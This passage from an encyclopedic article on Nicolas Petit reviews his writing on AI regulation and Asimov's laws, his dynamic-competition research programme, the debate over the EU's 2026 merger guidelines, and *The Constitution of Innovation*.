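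Under the "ethical" model, regulation rests on moral principles. Petit and De Cooman give three objections. Companies can promote voluntary ethics to delay binding law, and critics had said that the AI HLEG's own guidelines contained no enforceable requirements. Companies can also move their research to countries with weaker standards. And people disagree about ethics. In the Moral Machine experiment, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, and the preferences differed between the West, the East and the South. This last objection is weaker than it seems, because people can disagree about the hardest cases and still agree on most others. Elsewhere in the paper, Petit and De Cooman note that AI ethics codes around the world converge on much the same principles.

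The "risk regulation" model aims to prevent harm in advance, with measures that grow stricter as the risk grows, but it is vulnerable to knee-jerk reactions. If an airliner crashes because of a faulty AI autopilot, the public may demand a return to human pilots even if they crash more often. It would be better to improve how pilots and machines work together.

Petit and De Cooman also weigh new legislation against leaving disputes to the courts. Regulation can slow innovation, and interest groups can shape it to their advantage. Car insurers, for instance, have a reason to lobby for compulsory driver insurance even for cars that drive themselves. Legislators also face the Collingridge dilemma: early on, they know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change. But relying only on courts has a drawback too, because investors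 avoid products when they cannot predict who will be liable. Petit and De Cooman conclude that society needs both, and that the choice between them should depend on the kind of externality.

### The fifth model and "existernalities"

The robot gardener illustrates their own model. Suppose it mistakes the neighbour's cat for a pest and sprays it with pesticide. This is a discrete externality, meaning one that is personal, random, rare or endurable. The neighbour can sue, and a court can apply existing law. A mistaken judgment does limited harm, and courts can learn from each other's decisions.

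Petit and De Cooman call an externality systemic if it affects a large group, or is foreseeable, frequent or lasting. An example would be robots putting most of the gardeners in a region out of work. No lawsuit between neighbours could settle that, so they say legislators should consider a new rule, perhaps a special tax on heavily automated industries. Legislators should estimate the rule's costs and benefits, try it in a limited area, and measure the results. The paper's example of such testing is Japan's "Tokku" zones, where robot makers could run trials on public roads.

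The last category covers effects that could end humanity as we know it or destroy the moral foundations of society. Petit and De Cooman call these effects "existernalities" and define them as global, improbable, unpredictable and terminal. They quote Elon Musk's story of a self-improving AI whose only goal is to pick strawberries, and which ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Some existernalities are good, such as cosmic exploration or virtual immortality. Because the risk of human extinction can't be tested safely, Petit and De Cooman want lawmakers to regulate in advance and with expert advice.

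The core of this comes from the 2017 paper, which already included the three kinds of externality and the idea of matching the legal response to them. The 2020 paper gives much more space to ethics and no longer has a separate section on liability.

Petit and De Cooman admit that their categories are not clear-cut. When a self-driving car injures a bystander, the harm looks discrete because it falls on one person, but the accident also exposes a defect that worries everyone else on the road. The problem is probably worse than they suggest, because many machines can run the same software. If each robot gardener poisons a cat once in ten years, the event is rare for any one neighbour. But 100,000 of them would poison 10,000 cats a year, a number a regulator could predict fairly well. The same mistake would then be a matter for both the courts and the legislature.

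The case for acting early on existernalities compares two errors. A false alarm would restrict a harmless technology, but failing to restrict one that destroys humanity would leave nobody to correct the mistake. Petit and De Cooman conclude that this "excuses any and every" false alarm.

The comparison supports a lot of caution, even against unlikely dangers, but not that conclusion. Suppose we value the loss from extinction at €1,000 trillion, and a ban on some line of research costs €1 trillion. If the ban lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred, it is worth €10 trillion on average and we should adopt it. If it lowers the risk by one in a million, it is worth only €1 billion, a thousandth of its cost. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would avoid this result, but then any imaginable danger would justify any ban. A false alarm could also be fatal, for example if the banned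 research would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

The argument also fits badly with the rest of the paper. Petit and De Cooman criticise knee-jerk bans and want legislators to test the costs and benefits of rules on systemic externalities, but here they drop that requirement. They describe existernalities as "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that nobody predicts. A few pages earlier, they had said that focusing on black swans in order to avoid them was a waste of time and resources.

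Petit and De Cooman were more practical about who should regulate. They saw the problem as global, but thought large international organisations often get stuck, as the United Nations had over autonomous weapons. Regional bodies such as the EU might do better at first, they suggested, though they were not confident. They noted that the AI HLEG "failed to adopt red lines" on research into AI consciousness, lethal autonomous weapons or citizen scoring. Its members had discussed limits on military AI at the first meeting, which Petit missed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 later banned some forms of social scoring, but it does not apply to military systems.

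### Asimov and the AI Act

After criticizing lawyers for relying on science fiction, De Cooman and Petit (2023) wrote a long article, *Asimov for Lawmakers*, about how to use it well. Lawmakers were already citing Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them, and preserve itself, in that order of priority. The European Parliament referred to the laws in 2017, and in 2020 a French legislator proposed adding them to the preamble of the constitution. De Cooman and Petit point out that Asimov's stories are about the failure of these laws.

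In "Runaround", for instance, two scientists on Mercury send an expensive robot to fetch selenium, without saying that their lives depend on it. The manufacturer has given this model an unusually strong instinct for self-preservation, and there is danger near the selenium pool. At a certain distance the weak order and the strong instinct balance exactly, so the robot circles the pool while the oxygen supply runs down. In *The Naked Sun*, neither robot knowingly breaks a law when one puts poison in a glass and another, unaware of the poison, hands the glass to the victim.

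De Cooman and Petit draw seven lessons from Asimov, most of them about "regulation by design", or building the rules into the machine. They think societies will always try this, that it will always fail in some cases, and that human experts will have to sort out the failures. They also answer their earlier complaint about flying cars by saying that lawmakers should trust science fiction more when it stays close to real science, as Asimov's 1953 story about self-driving cars did.

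De Cooman and Petit connect this to the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Article 9 required developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible through adequate design and development", a discussion they credit Asimov with foreseeing. They warn lawmakers not to treat code as a substitute for law, since somebody still has to decide the moral questions. That criticism does not seem to apply much to the proposal, which was itself ordinary law requiring companies to design their products safely.

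De Cooman and Petit's last argument is that the Three Laws are not really laws. A person can choose to break a legal rule, but Asimov's robots can no more break theirs than a human can escape his or her DNA. This account fits conventional software better than current AI models, which learn their behaviour from data and sometimes fail to follow instructions. That unreliability strengthens the pair's case for keeping ordinary law, since a developer cannot be sure that such a model will follow a rule built into it.

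## The European University Institute and dynamic competition

In 2020 Petit took up the chair in competition law at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence. Six European states founded the institute by treaty in 1972, mainly to train doctoral students in law, economics, history and the social sciences. It includes the Robert Schuman Centre for Advanced Studies, where people from these disciplines work together on European integration and policy. Petit's post was a "joint chair", shared between the Law Department and the Centre, so it combined a law professorship with a place in the Centre's policy research. The Centre issued his 2020 paper on AI regulation, for example. In December 2023 the Centre organised the EUI's *Chief Economists Roundtable*, at which four former chief economists of the Commission's competition department gave their views on its enforcement.

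Biographies differ on whether he has left Liège. The College of Europe wrote at the time of the appointment that he would be on "special leave" from his Liège professorship, and ProMarket still describes him that way. Petit's CV lists the Liège post as ending in 2019, with the note "on leave", and the European University Institute treats it as a former job. He has headed the institute's Law Department since 2023 and translates his title as "Dean".

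He has also been a visiting professor at the College of Europe since 2019, in its economics department and its programme on European law and economic analysis. In 2025 he held a visiting post at George Mason University in Virginia, where his subject was the comparative regulation of digital platforms.

### The dynamic competition programme

In his work on moligopoly, Petit had argued that a technology firm with a monopoly may still fear a product that nobody has invented yet. In Florence he developed this idea into a research programme that also covered other industries. Petit, Unekbas and colleagues define dynamic competition as competition "to change the basis of competition itself", often through new technology. Two petrol stations that undercut each other by a cent a litre are in ordinary, static competition. A company that sells drivers an electric car and a home charger competes with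 both stations dynamically, because its customers stop buying petrol.

His main partner in this work is David Teece, a business scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Teece is known for the theory of "dynamic capabilities", which concerns how well a firm can reorganise its people, knowledge and equipment when technology changes. In a 2021 article on Big Tech in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, he and Petit argued that competition policy should favour dynamic over static competition.

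The following year Petit co-founded a research network, the Dynamic Competition Initiative (DCI). According to David J. Teece's *Dynamic Competition Initiative*, an announcement of the launch panel on 21 July, Berkeley, the EUI and VU Amsterdam supported the network. The panel included the antitrust lawyer Bill Kovacic and the management scholar Constance Helfat. This mix is useful because antitrust has taken most of its economics from the study of prices and output, while management scholars study why some firms succeed in changing their products and others fail.

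Some antitrust scholars see the programme as a new version of the Chicago school, whose lawyers and economists used price theory from the 1950s onwards to argue that many practices the courts condemned were efficient. American enforcement became more lenient as their influence grew. In *Situating the Dynamic Competition Approach*, Petit, Schrepel and Heiden (2026) accept the comparison only in part. They describe their approach as focused on innovation, empirical, interdisciplinary and friendly to enforcement, and use past cases to illustrate how it differs from the Chicago school.

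The word "empirical" still partly describes an ambition. The article appeared in the *Antitrust Bulletin* in March 2026. In April the DCI held its third annual conference in Florence, and the organisers acknowledged in the European University Institute's *Dynamic Competition* that "some ambiguity persists" about how to define dynamic competition, how to measure it and what it implies for policy. They noted that authorities and courts now mention the concept routinely but understand it to varying degrees.

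Petit and Teece also started the *Journal of Dynamic Competition* to fill these gaps, and they co-edit it. World Scientific publishes it with free access. It debuted on 27 March 2026 at the American Bar Association's antitrust meeting in Washington, according to the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Launch of the Journal of Dynamic Competition*.

### Judging a merger by capabilities

A conventional merger review starts with the products that the two firms sell today. One common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of all the market shares. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. If one firm has 40% of a market and the other does not sell there, the rise is 2 × 40 × 0 = 0, so the index does not indicate any loss of competition.

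The dynamic approach also considers what each firm could make. Petit and his colleagues' favourite example is the merger that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron announced in 2013. Both companies built machines that make computer chips. Applied Materials led in deposition, the laying of thin films on a silicon wafer, and Tokyo Electron led in coating and etching. Petit and his colleagues consider the deal harmless from a static point of view, because the two firms did not compete closely in existing products.

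The US Department of Justice nevertheless opposed the merger, and the companies abandoned it in 2015. Officials had considered the firms' experience in materials science and machine design, their research facilities, and their financial capacity to survive failed projects. Either firm could use these assets to develop machines it did not yet sell. The officials also concluded that the two were the largest competitors able to develop and supply high-volume equipment of this kind, leaving aside lithography (the printing of circuit patterns with light). A merger would therefore have removed one of the few companies likely to invent the next generation of machines, so on this reading the department did not have to predict which particular machine would be lost.

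### The dispute over the EU's merger guidelines

This way of thinking became a practical matter on 30 April 2026, when the European Commission (2026) published draft guidelines on how it assesses mergers. They were to replace texts from 2004 and 2008. The legal test stayed the same: the Commission can prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. But the draft gave much more weight to innovation and investment. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, a law firm's summary, lists three ways in which a merger might harm innovation:

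- The firms have overlapping research projects.
- They have overlapping capabilities to innovate, at the level of the industry.
- One of them would probably have entered the other's market.

The second comes close to the reasoning in Applied Materials. *EU merger control reimagined*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, noted that a separate theory about lost investment could apply even if the merging firms' products did not overlap.

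Critics object that dynamic competition is in practice always a reason to leave mergers alone. If technology changes quickly, any monopoly may be temporary and any intervention may prevent an invention. Petit answered with Selcukhan Unekbas, who took his doctorate at the EUI, Bowman Heiden of Berkeley, and Pierre Regibeau, the Commission's chief competition economist from 2019 to 2023. They wrote that the concept describes competition and does not prescribe more or less enforcement. Besides Applied Materials, they gave three cases in which authorities had used it against a merger:

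- **Visa and Plaid.** Visa handled about 70% of online debit payments in the United States. Plaid connected financial apps to people's bank accounts and planned a service that would let shoppers pay directly from the bank. Visa's internal documents called the purchase an "insurance policy".
- **Nvidia and Arm.** Arm licensed chip designs to Nvidia's competitors. The European Commission feared that Nvidia would restrict their access, and that they would stop sharing their plans with Arm once a rival owned it.
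- **Adobe and Figma.** Figma had 80% of the market for product design software. Adobe had spent two years on a competing tool and put it on hold before the merger. The British authority also thought that Figma had the engineers and the record to challenge Adobe's Illustrator and Photoshop.

These cases are enough to refute the claim that dynamic competition never supports intervention. The Figma case is probably the strongest, because in 2025 Figma did release a drawing tool that competes with Illustrator. Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron are still investing heavily in research, but that proves little, since a merged company might have done so too. The companies also abandoned all four deals before a court could rule on the theory.

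Petit and his co-authors go further and say they know of more well-documented cases where dynamic arguments stopped a merger than where they saved one. This claim is weaker because they chose cases that came up repeatedly in DCI discussions, and American authorities usually publish little about mergers they let through, so successful dynamic defences are harder to find.

Larry Landman, who has written about innovation and mergers for three decades, replied that the framework "doesn't exist". He thinks an authority can block a merger only if the firms make competing products or are trying to make products that would compete. Otherwise they are not competitors, and the case is too speculative to satisfy a court. He also does not believe officials can assess capabilities, since firms often misjudge their own and fail to make what they set out to make. Almost every firm has some of the skills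 it needs for its next product, so an authority learns very little by identifying them. He regards Nvidia and Arm as an ordinary case of a supplier that might cut off its owner's rivals.

His best evidence concerns Applied Materials. Justice Department officials had written that the merger might lead to the "monopolization" of deposition and etching tools, which both firms already sold. In a static analysis, if the shares in the example above were 40% and 10%, the index would rise by 800 points, enough to trigger the presumption in the American guidelines then in force that the merger would increase market power. On Landman's reading, the department had a conventional case about existing tools and a second one about better versions of them.

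However, Landman also relies on capabilities. He accepts that few firms competed to make the better tools because few had the assets and abilities to do it. The real disagreement seems to be about how precisely an authority must describe the future product. An authority can easily name "better etching tools" in advance, but if it insists on a named product, it could miss a merger between the two firms most likely to replace etching altogether. If it doesn't have to name anything, it could object to almost any merger between capable firms. Petit and his co-authors do not offer a rule for how precise the description must be, and they say that somebody still has to develop the frameworks.

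In ProMarket's *2026 EU Draft Merger Guidelines Symposium* (2026), Unekbas objected that the draft guidelines confused capabilities with resources. A laboratory is a resource, while the ability to turn its results into a working machine is a capability. The same objection applies to the article he wrote with Petit, which counts research facilities and money among the capabilities of Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Anouk van der Veer, Max van Iersel and Giorgio Monti found that the draft also used "dynamic" and "competitiveness" inconsistently.

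The Commission adopted the guidelines on 7 December 2026, and they apply to mergers notified from January 2027. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), they include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, for which Petit had advocated tougher treatment in his 2020 book. They also set out how companies can argue that a merger will benefit innovation, even if the benefits take longer to appear.

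An "Innovation Shield" protects unproblematic deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups. The law firm Ashurst explained that the draft version covered a small innovative company if its business did not overlap with the other party's. If the businesses overlapped, the parties had to stay below certain market shares and leave enough competition in innovation.

The new rules could make enforcement stricter or more lenient. On the day they were adopted, The Brussels Times published both *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) and *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was no "blank cheque" for oligopolies or monopolies, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026). Anthony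 Whelan, the head of the Commission's competition department, had told a conference in June that the draft did not "make anything possible that was not previously possible", MLex (2026) reported. The effect may be small because the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed over the past ten years, 95% of them without conditions.

### Funding and affiliations

The Berkeley Policy Institute's *Competition and Competitiveness in the Digital Economy* describes a project that builds on the DCI's work and helps to develop the network's journal. A grant from Apple and private donations pay for the project, and the institute says it keeps complete editorial independence. This does not show who funds the DCI itself, or that Petit has received money from Apple.

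Petit, Heiden and Unekbas reported no conflicts of interest in the ProMarket article on the four mergers. Heiden leads the Berkeley project and Unekbas is on its staff. Apple was not a party to any of the mergers, but it has an interest in how authorities treat large technology firms. Regibeau disclosed that he is an affiliate of the consultancy Analysis Group and that he had worked on the Nvidia case at the Commission, so he was helping to judge a decision in which he had taken part.

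In 2021, Petit wrote for the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre that is often sceptical of new antitrust rules. The centre has an author page for him, but that is not evidence that it pays him.

### The Constitution of Innovation

In an earlier ProMarket article, Petit wrote that competition policy had a "small but significant role" in closing Europe's innovation gap with the United States and China. He was commenting on the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. A year later he co-wrote a much broader plan with Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics and former member of the European Parliament, and Bengt Holmström, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2016 and also teaches part-time at the EUI. *The Constitution of Innovation* (Garicano, Holmström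 and Petit, 2025) argues that the EU should concentrate on prosperity and do less, but do it better.

They start from slow growth. Average income in western Europe's core economies has grown by 0.7% a year since 2004, against about 2% in the United States. Over twenty years, the first rate adds 15% to incomes and the second adds 49%. Garicano and his co-authors blame an EU that regulates everything from marmalade to political advertising but neglects its internal market. They make six proposals, none of which they think requires a new treaty:

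1. Stop using directives, which each member state has to turn into national law, often with additions of its own. Use regulations, which apply directly and in the same form everywhere.
2. Create specialised commercial courts where a company can challenge a national trade barrier and get a decision within 180 days.
3. When the EU regulates an internal-market matter, make national and local rules on that matter lapse automatically.
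4. Offer companies a "28th regime", an optional European company law alongside the 27 national ones. An earlier attempt, the European Company, attracted at most 5,000 of the EU's 23 million corporations.
5. Use existing institutions where possible, for instance by letting the Unified Patent Court hear trademark and copyright disputes.
6. Give laws an expiry date unless evidence shows they are still needed, and make the Parliament and the Council assess the costs of their own amendments.

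Most of this would help a small firm more than a large one, which can afford lawyers in 27 countries. It also fits Petit's interest in dynamic competition, because new firms can threaten established ones only if they can grow. But although Garicano and his co-authors praise variety and want countries to accept each other's standards, their first and third proposals would replace national rules with uniform ones. They reply that the EU should do this in far fewer areas.

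Speakers at the DCI's own conference in April 2026 had more practical doubts. According to the Berkeley Policy Institute's *Constitution of Innovation Panel at 3rd DCI Conference*, they asked who would enforce the 28th regime, since neither the EU nor national administrations are equipped to monitor it uniformly. They also warned that expiry dates might create more uncertainty than the laws themselves, because nobody would know which rules applied after a law lapsed. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a plan meant to give investors "unwavering legal certainty".

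Digital law is the paper's main example of overregulation. Garicano and his co-authors argue that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, favours American technology giants, which can afford to comply, over European start-ups, which can't. They cite a study that found the law reduced venture investment in EU technology firms by 26% relative to the United States. They say the AI Act repeats the mistake by imposing technical requirements before Europe has created "even one major AI company". In Il Foglio's *The bicycle belongs to Draghi but Europe is pedalling* (2026), Garicano was asked whether Europe can regulate innovation that it does not produce, and said he thought "it was a crazy idea".

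Salter, in *Three Big Ideas #48*, welcomed the paper and called both laws acts of self-sabotage. But Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, called the paper "largely anecdotal" in *About 'The Constitution of Innovation'* (2025). He pointed out that the investment data ended in April 2019, less than a year after the GDPR took effect. He is right that such early data cannot establish lasting harm, and the study they come from has "Short-Run Effects" in its title. Investors may have waited to see how authorities would apply the law and then returned.

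Mantelero also objects to the emphasis on prosperity. The EU's treaties protect fundamental rights as well, and he notes that other countries have grown richer without becoming freer or more democratic. Garicano and his co-authors partly anticipate this objection by arguing that only a growing economy can pay for Europe's other goals. That is a good argument for the welfare state, which costs money, but a weaker one for privacy, which a government can protect or neglect at almost any level of income.

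The paper also marks a change of emphasis on AI for Petit. In 2020 he and De Cooman wanted lawmakers to act early against AI risks that could end humanity, even if some alarms proved false. In the 2025 paper, he and his new co-authors complain of Europe's "risk paranoia" and say that its precautionary approach discourages bold bets on AI. The two positions are compatible if early regulation applies only to the most extreme dangers. Garicano, Holmström and Petit accept that "some risks require prudence", but do not specify which AI risks they mean.
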